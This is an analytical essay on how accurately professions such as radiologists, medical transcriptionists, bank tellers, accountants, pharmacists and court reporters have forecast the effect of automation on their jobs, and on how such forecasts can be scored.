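# How well professions have predicted their own fate under automation

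## Whose forecasts, about what, and how to score them

When machines start to take over part of an occupation's work, its members tend to forecast their own future. Professional associations publish reassurances, unions publish warnings, and practitioners give their views to surveys and reporters. Many of these forecasts are now old enough to check, and some have proved more accurate than others, as two from American medicine show. Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017) reported that Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, argued at his profession's annual meeting that November that both artificial intelligence (AI) and radiologists were there to stay in radiology. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in the past ten years, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists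 were obsolete*. In May 2001 Claudia Tessier, chief executive of the American Association for Medical Transcription, was just as hopeful about transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes. *Technology will increase value of transcriptionists* (2001) reported her forecast that speech recognition software would write a first draft for transcriptionists to edit, and that the more knowledgeable among them would have "wonderful" opportunities. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted close to 100,000 wage and salary jobs in the occupation in 1999, in *Medical transcriptionists* (2001), and gives a figure of 42,000 for 2025 in its *Medical Transcriptionists*.

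Langlotz and Tessier were both interested parties. An interested party gains or loses depending on whether people believe a forecast or whether it comes true. They also spoke for incumbents, the people and organisations already doing the work that a machine might take over. Incumbents nearly always have an interest, but so do the firms that sell the machine and the employers who hope to save on wages, and it is not always obvious which forecast would benefit them. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, co-founded a company whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of AI replacing the whole profession never made much sense. His company sells AI, but it also needs radiologists to buy it.

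### Four things a forecast can be about

A capability forecast is a prediction of what a machine will be able to do, and when. An adoption forecast is a prediction of how widely and how soon people will use the machine. Adoption depends on capability but also on the machine's cost, the law, who is responsible for its mistakes and whether anyone reorganises the work around it. An employment forecast is a prediction of how many people will work in an occupation, or what they will earn. A job-content forecast is a prediction of what work the people who remain in the occupation will do.

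Spokespeople rarely distinguish between these. Suppose a transcriptionist had said in 2001, "AI will not replace us." That is true today in the sense that about 42,000 people still do the work. It is false if "us" means the occupation at its 2001 size, or if listeners took it to mean that software would never produce a usable draft. Tessier's actual forecast was more careful, and she was right about the content of the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now describes speech recognition software preparing the draft and a transcriptionist correcting it against the recording, which is very nearly the arrangement she described. But she was much too optimistic about the occupation's prospects, though she never predicted a number of jobs.

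Langlotz ended an editorial with the line "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't", which the Radiological Society of North America's *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* quotes. The line is a fairly clear forecast of adoption but not a forecast of employment, since it would be equally true if the radiologists who use AI each did twice the work and half of all radiologists left the profession.

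Outsiders make the opposite mistake and read capability forecasts as job forecasts. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be technically able to do any work a man can do, and people have quoted the line as a failed prediction ever since. Muehlhauser (2016) points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services, so he was forecasting a division of labour. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, reviewed newer research and found that most methods for predicting automation still rate what machines could do in principle, leaving out costs, incentives and the reorganisation of work. Many also do not distinguish between machines that do a task and machines that help a person do it faster.

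Langlotz gave Smithsonian Magazine a hypothetical example of why a program could outperform radiologists without replacing them. Suppose a program finds 95 per cent of the nodules on a chest scan and a radiologist finds 90. The radiologist will still catch some of the ones the program misses. If the two made their mistakes independently, together they would miss only half of one per cent. The example does not settle whether a hospital would pay a radiologist's salary for that improvement.

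### Why automating tasks need not cut jobs

The standard example is the cash machine, which took over bank tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. American banks installed it in large numbers from the mid-1990s. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The total number of tellers in urban branches therefore fell by only about 7 per cent (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), although the number per branch fell by more than a third. Growth in population and incomes and looser state banking laws also increased the number of branches, so lower running costs explain only part of the growth.

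Automation can also make the remaining tasks more valuable. Once tellers spent less time counting cash, their dealings with customers mattered more to the bank, particularly with small businesses that might buy other services. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that journalists and even expert commentators overstate how far machines substitute for people because they overlook such complementarities.

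The net effect on employment depends on the demand response, the change in how much of a service people buy when automation makes it cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, describes this with a short model. If each worker produces A units, competition lowers the price of a unit to its labour cost, which is the wage divided by A. The number of workers needed is the quantity people buy at that price, divided by A. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. In the model, a one per cent rise in output per worker changes employment by e − 1 per cent.

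If output per worker doubles, the price halves, and e stays constant over this large change, people buy 2^e times as much as before. Since each worker produces twice as much, the labour needed is multiplied by 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1).

| Price elasticity of demand (e) | Quantity bought (before = 100) | Workers needed (before = 100) | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | −29% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | none |
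| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | +41% |

The machine is the same in all three rows, so even a perfect forecast of its capability and adoption would not show whether the occupation was about to lose 30% of its jobs or gain 40%. That depends on the customers, about whom neither engineers nor practitioners have special knowledge.

Some professions do not meet the model's conditions. If the seller keeps the saving instead of lowering the price, people buy no more than before and half of the workers lose their jobs. If a machine does the entire job, extra demand creates no work for people; Bessen leaves such cases out of the model and considers them rare. The elasticity of demand also changes over time. In the nineteenth century output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Bessen argues that at high prices cloth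 has many uses that buyers cannot yet afford, while at low prices most of those uses are already met, so further price cuts add little to sales. American mills making broadwoven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade. Employment in steel and car making rose and fell in the same way. A weaver who forecast in 1850 that better looms would mean more weavers would have been right for decades, but the same forecast a century later would have been badly wrong.

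### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, a reader needs to know what quantity it predicts, by what date, and which source will supply the outcome. Many forecasts don't make this clear. Luu graded old predictions by well-known futurists and found John Naisbitt's, and most of Alvin Toffler's, too vague to score. Lenient grading is just as harmful. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, but Luu graded the same list and got 7 per cent.

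Estimates of how many bank tellers there were in 2010 differ widely. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that more than 340,000 teller jobs remain, nearly 30 per cent fewer than in 2010, which implies about 480,000 in that year. A University of Michigan account of the cash machine puts the 2010 figure at about 600,000, which would make the fall over 40 per cent. A forecast that a third of teller jobs would go could pass or fail depending on the count used, so scorers have to choose their source before they see the result.

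A forecast's score also depends on which quantity is measured. The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose by 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, but AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* quotes the lead researcher on that count as finding almost no change per head of population. For pay, the score can depend on which members of a profession are counted. Bessen's 2015 article describes how the best-paid graphic designers pulled well ahead while the median wage stagnated for thirty years, so a forecast that "designers will do well out of computers" is right about the best paid but wrong about the median designer.

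The hardest part of scoring these forecasts is estimating what would have happened to the occupation without the technology. An occupation can grow while a machine is costing it jobs, if it would otherwise have grown faster. Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimated this for American translators by comparing 695 local labour markets that took up Google Translate to different degrees after 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used it more, and the pattern survived checks intended to rule out other causes. Frey's *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* gives the rounded estimate that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs appeared between 2010 and 2023 than would have without machine translation. A comparison between places cannot pick up a loss that hit every place equally, so the true number could well be higher. A forecast that translators would still be in work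 would score well against observed employment, but a forecast that the software would do them no harm would score badly against this estimate. Few occupations have such an estimate, so most forecasts can be scored only against observed employment, which tends to overrate optimists in growing fields and pessimists in shrinking ones.

Scores should also account for how hard a forecast was to get right. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent in Luu's exercise, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. Similarly, a profession that forecasts "some change" will usually be right.

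### What a stake does to a forecast

A stake in the outcome can affect a forecast in three ways. The first is strategy, in which forecasters say what they benefit from having others believe. The second is wishful belief, which is sincere. People who have spent ten years learning a skill want it to keep its value, so they notice the evidence that it will. The third is inside knowledge, which improves the forecast. Tessier foresaw the editing job so accurately because she knew that doctors do not speak the way they write, and that a fluent draft can put an operation on the wrong side of the body. Luu likewise found that the better forecasters had deep knowledge of their field, although he picked those forecasters from memory and admits that this could bias the result. Inside knowledge probably helps most in predicting the content of the job and least in predicting the number of jobs, which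 depends on prices and buyers.

Members of a profession who make reassuring forecasts about its future usually have a particular audience in mind. Some want to keep attracting recruits. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worried that talk of replacement would put off medical students and worsen the shortage of radiologists. Another audience is clients. Tessier remarked in 2001 that the electronic patient record had brought transcription the kind of interest her association's marketing had failed to win. Professional associations also have their own members in mind, who are unlikely to keep paying dues if the association tells them to find other work.

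Professions can also gain from raising alarm. A profession that wants a licensing rule or a minimum staffing law must persuade legislators that the danger is real, and a union bargaining for severance pay or job guarantees has reason to describe the threat as large and close. The same body may offer both reassurance and warning. HealthExec's *AI won't replace radiologists, but it should make them better physicians* reports a commentary led by Bibb Allen of the American College of Radiology, which promised radiologists considerable benefits from AI and warned that they "could be marginalized" if they did nothing. The warning was a call to action, so it is hard to score as a forecast. If radiologists did act, their survival would count neither for it nor against it.

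Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. If enough medical students had believed the 2016 prediction that AI would soon outdo radiologists and had chosen another specialty, the number of radiologists would have fallen without a machine replacing any of them.

### The limits of the record

No one keeps a full register of what professions have forecast about themselves. The surviving cases are the ones somebody found worth repeating, and spectacular errors are more quotable than dull successes. An association that correctly predicted in 1985 that word processors would change its members' work somewhat would have left little trace. Muehlhauser found a similar distortion in the history of AI. About 70 per cent of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups of people, and some of the most famous failures were exaggerated in the retelling. A 1970 *Life* magazine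 article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. A tally of hits and misses from such material is therefore a poor guide to how often professions are right, but the cases are better evidence of how forecasts go wrong.

In some cases the technology is also still spreading, so the outcome so far may not be the final one. Bank tellers are the clearest example. In 2010 the forecast that tellers would survive the cash machine looked correct, and economists were still citing it as reassurance in 2015. By then the number of bank branches was already falling. It peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). The cash machine had automated one task, while the banking app, as Fortune (2026) puts it, automated the whole trip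 to the bank, and the share of customers who relied mainly on branches fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035. The forecast was right about the cash machine, but a teller who relied on it when choosing a career may still have lost the job.

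## Accountants and pharmacists: planning studies whose dates have passed

The forecast that reassured bank tellers had no date, so nobody could say when it had expired. In a planning study, a profession gathers its members to describe what their work will look like in a chosen future year. American accountants did this for 2011 and again for 2025, and American pharmacists did it for 2020, so anyone can now compare their expectations with what happened.

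### Accountants look ahead to 2011

In the late 1990s the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for licensed accountants (CPAs), ran the CPA Vision Project with the state accounting societies. According to AICPA's *CPA Vision* (1999), 3,353 CPAs took part in 177 day-long forums, with 2011 as the target year. Only 4 per cent of the participants were under 30. A consulting firm that specialised in such exercises designed the method. Groups of about 19 people started from the same account of world political, economic and technological trends, considered how these might affect the profession, and listed the services and skills it would need. In January 1998, 57 delegates condensed the lists into a statement of purpose. Because every group worked from the same material, the participants' opinions are much weaker evidence than 3,353 independent forecasts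 would be.

The AICPA warned that new technologies were replacing many of the "traditional, essential skills" of CPAs, and that clients saw less value in accounting, auditing and tax preparation. It also warned that competitors without a licence were multiplying and fewer students were choosing the profession. The issues that participants rated highest included the market's demand for "less audit and accounting and more value-adding consulting services" and the need for CPAs to stop depending on regulation to keep them in business.

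Robert Elliott, who chaired the AICPA's board, argued in *Who Are We As a Profession—and What Must We Become?* (2000) that software was already making tax and audit work less labour-intensive, and that over the long term businesspeople would not pay a CPA to run a program they could run themselves. Banks that already scored borrowers by computer might turn to automated audits too. This forecast strengthened Elliott's case for a bigger AICPA role. He wanted the institute, which he called the members' only effective vehicle, to develop new services, market the CPA "brand" and run a web-based knowledge hub. The forecast can still look disinterested, because chairmen of professional associations rarely tell members that their main services have poor prospects.

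The participants gave no numbers, so their predictions can be scored only roughly. They were right about technology's effect on tasks, since software did take over much routine bookkeeping and tax preparation. But the number of US jobs for accountants and auditors grew from about 1.1 million in the late 1990s to a little over 1.2 million around 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who did the more routine work, fell. The count of accountants includes many people without a CPA licence, so it is an imperfect measure of how CPAs fared.

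The forecast of falling demand for audits failed within five years. Late in 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and in July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act required managers of listed companies to assess their internal financial controls, and auditors of larger companies to report on those controls. Audit fees rose steeply. The Act also barred auditors from selling bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and several kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, which pushed accountants serving those clients away from the work the forums had favoured and back towards the audit. Participants had hoped to stop depending on regulation, but the Act created a large new demand for their most traditional service.

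The participants may well have been right that companies valued audits less in 1998, but after 2002 the law obliged companies to buy more. Their mistake was to assume that the market sets demand for compliance work, when legislators largely decide it. Congress had required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, in response to an earlier crash. The forecast for consulting proved more accurate in the end. Three of the largest firms sold or spun off their consulting arms between 2000 and 2002, but they later built new ones.

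The worry about recruits also became outdated. Accounting became more popular with students in the years after the Act, and the number of graduates reached a record around 2012.

### A second accounting study, for 2025

By then the AICPA had finished another exercise, described in Journal of Accountancy's *CPA Horizons 2025* (2011). More than 5,600 CPAs took part in a year of surveys, forums and online discussions, from which a 21-member panel drew ten "insights". The panel concluded that CPAs had a bright future, provided they responded quickly to change.

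The mood had changed since 1998. The earlier forums had wanted to escape from regulated work, but the panel told the profession to stay vigilant in defending its unique role in audits. It also advised CPAs to use technology for efficiency and to take up mobile devices and social media. None of its ten insights concerned machines displacing accountants. Most were instructions that used the word "must", so they cannot turn out true or false.

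The same four tests can still be applied to the panel's general optimism. The panel did not anticipate the generative AI that accountants were using by 2025, though few people in 2011 did. It was right about compliance work, since audits remained legally required and the profession kept the work. It was also right about employment, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted nearly 1.6 million accountants and auditors in 2024. This was not hard to predict, because the occupation had been growing for decades.

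The panel was weakest on recruitment. It advised the profession to make itself attractive to young people but did not foresee that they would turn away from it. The number of accounting graduates began to fall in the second half of the 2010s, and bachelor's degrees dropped by nearly 8 per cent in the academic year 2021–22 alone. The AICPA later set up a national advisory group on the problem. The panel also remarked that baby boomers were not retiring, which was a fair description of 2011, but by 2025 the youngest boomers were 61.

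The 1998 participants and the 2011 panel both assumed that the current trend in recruitment would continue, although the booklet on the Vision Project had warned readers that "you can't extrapolate the future from the past". In 1998 participants listed the falling number of recruits as a threat, but the number then rose. The panel gave no warning in 2011, when the number was close to a record, and it then fell.

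The AICPA's current exercise, Rise2040, is still open. About 80 per cent of its respondents were optimistic about the profession's future. Because optimism is not a forecast of any specific quantity, anyone who wants to score it in 2040 should decide now whether to count licensed CPAs, their median pay or the number of people entering the profession. The optimists of 2011 would be right about total employment but wrong about the number of entrants.

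### Pharmacists look ahead to 2020

Prescriptions filled in American retail pharmacies rose by 44 per cent between 1992 and 1999, employers struggled to fill vacancies, and Congress ordered an inquiry into the shortage of pharmacists. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that tracks health workers, published its report in December 2000. *The Pharmacist Workforce* concluded that the causes of the shortage were unlikely to abate soon, and projected that the number of active pharmacists would grow only from 196,000 in 2000 to 224,500 in 2010. Of the 48 respondents to HRSA's request for comments, 35 were pharmacies, pharmacists or organisations representing them, and all but one of those who addressed the question thought that the shortage was real.

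The next autumn the Pharmacy Manpower Project held a conference to look further ahead. The project, now called the Pharmacy Workforce Center, has pharmacy associations on its board. According to *Additional Pharmacy Workforce Resources*, from the American Association of Colleges of Pharmacy (AACP), the 24 participants came from community, hospital and managed-care pharmacy, pharmacy schools, industry and government. They worked out which services patients would need in 2020 and how many pharmacists it would take to provide them. The trade magazine Drug Topics reported the figures in *Need for R.Ph.s to skyrocket*.

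| Type of work | Pharmacists in 2001 | Pharmacists needed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Filling prescriptions | 130,400 | 100,000 |
| Managing patients' medicines in primary care | 30,000 | 165,000 |
| Care in hospitals and other institutions, and drug safety and policy | 18,000 | over 128,000 |
| Industry, universities, government and consulting | 12,300 | 21,750 |

Brown (2013), in *A Looming Joblessness Crisis for New Pharmacy Graduates*, gives the totals as 417,000 full-time pharmacists needed and 260,000 expected, a shortfall of 157,000. Brown's starting figure of 136,400 pharmacists filling prescriptions agrees better with the federal count of 196,000 pharmacists in all.

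The table includes participants' estimate that Americans might fill more than 7.2 billion prescriptions a year by 2020, with only 100,000 pharmacists dispensing them. That comes to 72,000 prescriptions per pharmacist, about three times HRSA's estimate for a retail pharmacist in 1999. Automation, robots and technicians would have to handle the extra prescriptions.

Machines and technicians did take on much of the work. A busy day at a pharmacy went from 200 prescriptions to 400 or more by 2010, according to Pharmacy Times' *The Past, Present, and Future of the Pharmacy Workforce* (2026). HRSA's *The Adequacy of Pharmacist Supply* (2008) reports that the share of hospitals with robotic dispensing rose from 4.5 per cent in 1999 to 15 per cent in 2005. It also reports that automation in retail pharmacies cut dispensing time by only 10 to 15 per cent, and that in some studies it raised the number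 of prescriptions per pharmacist without any increase in counselling.

The second half of the forecast, that pharmacists would spend the freed time on patients, was badly wrong. Pharmacies could bill for drugs but mostly not for care, so they used the time to fill more prescriptions. Lucinda Maine, the AACP's executive vice-president and one of the 24 participants, told Drug Topics in 2002 that the most significant question was whether the health system would pay pharmacists for patient care. She was right, but the conference had based its headline figure on the assumption that the system would pay.

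The *2024 National Pharmacist Workforce Study* (Arya, Bakken and colleagues, 2025) found that 59 per cent of practising pharmacists worked in community pharmacies and 5 per cent in outpatient and primary care clinics. The conference had wanted about 40 per cent of all pharmacists in primary patient care. The comparison is loose, because community pharmacists also counsel and vaccinate people, and only 2.7 per cent of the pharmacists contacted gave a usable reply. Even so, the gap is far too wide for either problem to explain.

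### A shortage by one definition and a surplus by another

HRSA's 2008 study also made projections for 2020. It projected a supply of 260,000 full-time pharmacists and a demand for 289,000, a shortfall of 29,000 that was less than a fifth of the conference's. The two supply estimates were identical, but the conference had estimated need, meaning the care experts think patients ought to receive, while HRSA estimated demand, meaning the care patients and insurers will buy given the role pharmacists are likely to have. HRSA assumed that this role would stay much the same and that time saved by technicians and machines would offset any extra time spent on counselling. It added that demand would be higher if pharmacists moved into patient care in large numbers.

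*Examining the Pharmacist Labor Supply in the United States* (Watanabe, 2019) puts the number of working pharmacists in 2017 at 309,330. By HRSA's rule of thumb, 100 pharmacists do the work of about 85 full-time ones, so this was equivalent to roughly 263,000 full-time pharmacists. That was almost exactly the supply the conference had expected and about 154,000 short of the stated need, so the forecast was nearly perfect by its own definition. Yet in the same years pharmacists were complaining of too few jobs. UCSF's *The Missing 46,000* reports on a study, co-written by Watanabe, which found that the federal figures undercounted pharmacists. Adding the missing 46,000 would still leave the supply more than 100,000 below the stated need.

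The evidence of a weak market is fairly consistent. *Looking Ahead to 2030*, an article on pharmacy education, reports that pharmacist jobs grew by 20.5 per cent between 2002 and 2012, against a projected 30.1 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected no growth for 2018 to 2028. Pharmacy Times describes stagnant or falling wages and frequent layoffs in the 2010s. In 2018 HRSA reversed its earlier forecast and projected a surplus of between 18,640 and 50,720 pharmacists in 2030.

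Watanabe, a pharmacy professor, objected to that projection because HRSA had used the same model for pharmacists, audiologists and laboratory technicians, and the model could not capture a profession moving from selling products to providing care. He pointed out that the number of Americans over 65 per pharmacist had risen from 146 in 2008 to 164 in 2017. The population is ageing, but the rest of his argument repeats the 2001 conference's assumption that pharmacists' clinical role was about to expand. In its 2008 study, HRSA mostly assumed that it would not, and that assumption was more accurate up to 2020.

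### Forecasts that change their own outcome

HRSA's own shortage forecasts also failed, partly because people acted on them. In 2005 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 230,000 pharmacists, already more than HRSA had projected for 2010. In 2008 HRSA raised its projection of the number of pharmacists in 2020 by 50,000 and concluded that the country had trained more pharmacists in response to the earlier predictions and rising pay.

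The number of pharmacy schools grew from 82 in 2000 to 92 in 2005 and 141 by about 2020. Annual graduates rose from 7,300 to 14,556 over the same two decades. HRSA had planned for about 100 more graduates each year, which would have meant roughly 11,000 by 2020. In its model, producing 20 per cent more graduates than planned from 2010 onwards would raise the 2020 supply to 284,100 and cut the shortfall from 29,000 to under 5,000. The actual increase was larger, so extra graduates could have eliminated the shortage that HRSA forecast, but only a small part of the 157,000 shortfall forecast by the conference.

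It is hard to say how much of the expansion came from the forecasts. Students could see the vacancies and rising salaries without a projection, and applications to pharmacy schools more than tripled between 1998–99 and 2004–05. *A 15-Year Ecological Comparison for the Hiring Dynamics of Minnesota Pharmacies* traces the cycle of expansion and shortage to the 1970s, when federal grants paid schools for each student they enrolled. The grants ended in 1980, graduating classes shrank, and the pharmacists who had trained in the 1970s later retired in large numbers, which caused some of the shortage after 2000. But people did use the forecasts to justify new capacity. *Prescription for Maine*, a 2009 opinion piece in the Bangor Daily News, cited shortfalls "forecast until 2020" in support of the state's two pharmacy colleges.

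Opening schools in response to a shortage leads to a surplus because training takes so long. A new school needs years to open and several more to produce its first graduates, so when many schools react to the same shortage, their graduates arrive at about the same time, long after it began. The surplus hurts the graduates. Arya and colleagues found that pharmacists who finished between 2011 and 2020 owed an average of $170,079 in student loans, compared with $94,522 for those who finished in the decade before.

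Warnings of a pharmacist surplus helped push the profession towards a shortage. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist surplus could be a good thing-eventually* (2016) reported that Brown had urged pharmacy associations to speak out against any new schools. Students were also hearing bad news about working conditions. The number of applicants to pharmacy schools fell by 27 per cent in three years, from 15,335 in 2018–19 to 11,219 in 2021–22, according to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy. In *COVID proved pharmacists are vital* (November 2022), Ragan and Melchert, both deans of pharmacy schools, predicted a national shortage within 12 to 18 months. In KSMU's *Pharmacy school enrollment in the U.S. is dangerously low* (2024), Melchert and another dean pointed out that about 8,000 people would graduate in 2026, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 13,400 openings a year.

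The deans were partly right. In the 2024 workforce study, about 55 per cent of pharmacists reported a rise in base pay, up from 44 per cent in 2019, which the researchers thought might reflect a shortage. But by February 2026, Pharmacy Times described supply and demand as roughly balanced in most places, with available pharmacists turning down jobs because of the working conditions. In the 2024 study, 91 per cent of pharmacists in chain stores called their workload high or excessive. Part of the shortage employers experience is a lack of pharmacists willing to take those jobs. Applications have since begun to recover, so the cycle may be turning again.

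A shortage forecast affects groups within a profession differently. Pharmacy schools gain students, and chain stores gain a larger pool of staff and less pressure on wages. Working pharmacists can lose if too many people respond, although in 2001 they also stood to gain, because a forecast of unmet need helped their case for payment for clinical work. Court reporting schools have a similar interest in their profession's shortage forecast. Deans have reason to predict a shortage whether or not one is coming, though they may well be right.

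### Forecasts or plans

The professions can reasonably argue that they were not trying to predict anything. The AICPA described "visioning" as picturing the best possible future and then working back to the present, and it considered too much reliance on present facts an obstacle. Journal of Accountancy's *The Future — It Is Us* (1998) called the Vision Project's report a tool to help CPAs prepare for a very different future, and gave survival as the reason to change. The pharmacists' conference titled its report *Professionally Determined Need for Pharmacy Services in 2020*, and its participants explicitly distinguished need from demand. In Pharmacy Times' *Workforce Statistics Describe Supply. Patients Experience Access* (2026), the pharmacist Edward Carter defends the pharmacy colleges' latest forecast in the same way, praising it as a challenge to think strategically rather than an attempt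 to predict.

The defence holds for much of what these groups wrote. Like the call to action that radiologists received, a warning that people heed is hard to score as a forecast, but readers can check whether the profession did what it planned. Accountants expanded their advisory work without having to give up audits. Pharmacists won much of the legal authority they wanted, and by 2020 most states allowed them to prescribe in some form (University of Washington, 2020). They did not win the general right to bill for care, and without it most of the planned clinical jobs never appeared. In the 2004 workforce survey, pharmacists said they spent half their time dispensing and a third on counselling and managing drug use, and would like to reverse the proportions. The conference's table for 2020 gives figures much like the split they wanted.

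The defence is weaker when the figure is used outside the conference. The participants knew that 157,000 was a measure of need, but a student or state legislator who read that the need for pharmacists would "skyrocket" was unlikely to distinguish that from a forecast. The schools that gained from the confusion had little reason to correct it. A profession that intends a figure as a target can say so wherever it uses the figure, and can name the people who would have to agree to pay.

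A Pharmacy Times article expects demand for pharmacists to fall if AI makes dispensing cheaper while insurers keep cutting what they pay for it, and to hold steady or grow if pharmacies move to a business built on paid services. Maine also raised the condition that services be paid for in 2002, but did not forecast what would happen if they weren't.

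## Court reporters: two rival forecasts of one shortage

The stenographers' association paid for a forecast of a shortage of court reporters in the United States and used it to attract students. Supporters of digital recording then used the same figures to argue that stenography schools could never fill the gap.

### The job and its substitutes

Court reporters produce the word-for-word record of trials, hearings and depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial. Most are stenographers, who type on a machine that forms words from combinations of keys. They also note gestures, ask witnesses to repeat themselves and certify the finished transcript, which appeal courts depend on. Texas requires candidates to type 225 words a minute for five minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, according to *The Job That AI Was Supposed to Kill Needs More Humans* (Pohle, 2026).

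Digital recording replaces the stenographer in the courtroom with microphones and a "digital reporter", who runs the equipment and notes who is speaking. Someone still has to transcribe the recording. The Marshall Project's *In Court, Where Are Siri and Alexa?* (2019) describes people doing that work in courts that recorded their trials, but speech recognition can now write a first draft, as it already did then for doctors' dictation. Voice writers repeat everything they hear into a covered mask, and software converts their speech to text. Stenographers usually train for two or three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*, while digital reporters can qualify in weeks.

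### The stenographers' forecast

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) commissioned the *Court Reporting Industry Outlook Report* (2014) from Ducker Worldwide, a market research firm. Ducker estimated that the United States had 32,000 working stenographers in 2013, just enough to meet demand. It expected about 5,100 to retire over the next five years and at most 1,500 to join. For 2018, it forecast 27,700 stenographers and work for 33,200, a shortfall of 5,500.

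Ducker built these figures from 120 interviews, published statistics and an unpublished model. Reporting agencies, state associations, schools and industry associations supplied 59 per cent of the interviews. Many of these bodies stood to gain from new recruits, and experienced reporters typically owned the agencies. State certification boards supplied another 20 per cent, and law firms and courts, which buy the service, only 16 per cent. The interviewees were well placed to know how old reporters were and how many students were enrolling, but not how much courts would pay for stenographers in 2018.

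One stated purpose of the report was to provide a foundation for "marketing, advocacy, and many other business development initiatives". In *Take Note*, Lewellen, the NCRA's marketing director, explained that the association had wanted to counter talk that the profession was in decline. The NCRA built a national recruitment campaign on the results and announced more than 5,500 new jobs by 2018. But Ducker had forecast only 1,200 additional positions. The other 4,300 were existing jobs that retiring stenographers would leave unfilled.

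The supply arithmetic does not quite work. Taking 5,100 retirements from 32,000 and adding 1,500 entrants gives 28,400, not the headline 27,700. Ducker put the net loss at 3,500 to 4,000, so even its worst case leaves 28,000. Its state tables probably explain the discrepancy. They add up to about 31,450 stenographers in 2013 and 27,610 in 2018, a loss of 3,840, which is within Ducker's range. The headline seems to combine a starting figure rounded up by several hundred with an unrounded result. The error is small, but it makes up about an eighth of the forecast shortfall.

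Ducker's glossary defines demand in 2018 as what would remain after digital recording and voice writing had taken their estimated share. But it defines the shortfall, which is that demand minus supply, as the gap before any disruptive technology arrives. The main text excludes the effect of recording in places that had yet to adopt it. Ducker most likely counted the recording already in use and assumed that it would spread no further. Yet Ducker also warned that if schools did not produce more stenographers, alternative methods would "consume the gap". The 5,500 openings would therefore exist only if courts did not respond to the shortage as Ducker expected.

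### The same figures in rival hands

The Speech to Text Institute, a non-profit, supported digital reporting and said it also supported stenographers. *A Dire Court Reporter Shortage?* (Lerner, 2022) reports that the institute forecast 23,100 stenographers by 2023. It expected 1,120 to retire each year and 200 to join, a net loss of 920. Subtracting five years of that loss from Ducker's figure of 27,700 for 2018 gives exactly 23,100. The institute had apparently extended the stenographers' own forecast, including its arithmetic error, at a slightly faster rate of decline. Its executive director, Jim Cudahy, had held the same post at the NCRA when Ducker's report came out.

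The American Association of Electronic Reporters and Transcribers (AAERT), which represents digital reporters, paid for the next study, the *Court Reporting Industry 2025 Trends Report* (2025). The report opens by citing Ducker and estimates that the number of stenographers fell by 21 per cent in ten years.

| Sponsor of the forecast | Starting figure | Forecast | Remedy it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
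| NCRA (Ducker, 2014) | 32,000 in 2013 | 27,700 in 2018 | Train more stenographers |
| Speech to Text Institute (by 2022) | 32,000 in 2013 | 23,100 in 2023 | Use digital reporters as well |
| AAERT (2025) | About 23,000 | About 18,700 in 2029 | Remove legal barriers to digital reporting |

By 2022 the forecast was hurting the association that had commissioned it, because a shortage was an argument for buying microphones as well as for enrolling in stenography school. The NCRA's president, Debbie Dibble, told Lerner that some shortage claims were "a bit hyperbolic". That December an NCRA committee disowned the study in *The Demise of the Ducker Report* (2022), an article in the association's magazine, JCR. The committee called the projections five years out of date, questioned the sample of respondents and said that others were citing the report "to create the illusion of an unsolvable shortage".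 It also credited the NCRA's recruitment with reversing the trend. The NCRA has nevertheless kept the report on its statistics page.

### Were the supply forecasts right?

No one keeps a national register of stenographers, but California licenses its court reporters. Ducker forecast that their number would fall by 14 per cent in five years, from 7,130 to 6,110. The number of licensees fell by 19.2 per cent in the eight years to 2021–22, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Ducker's rate would have produced a fall of about 22 per cent over the same period. The forecast was close to the actual decline, although some licence holders may no longer be working.

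The committee's claim to have reversed the trend has less support. The state had 4,752 resident licensees in July 2023 and 4,625 active ones in June 2025, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Fact Sheet* (2025). New licences rose from 121 in 2023–24 to 176 the following year, but about 46 per cent of active licences were at least 30 years old.

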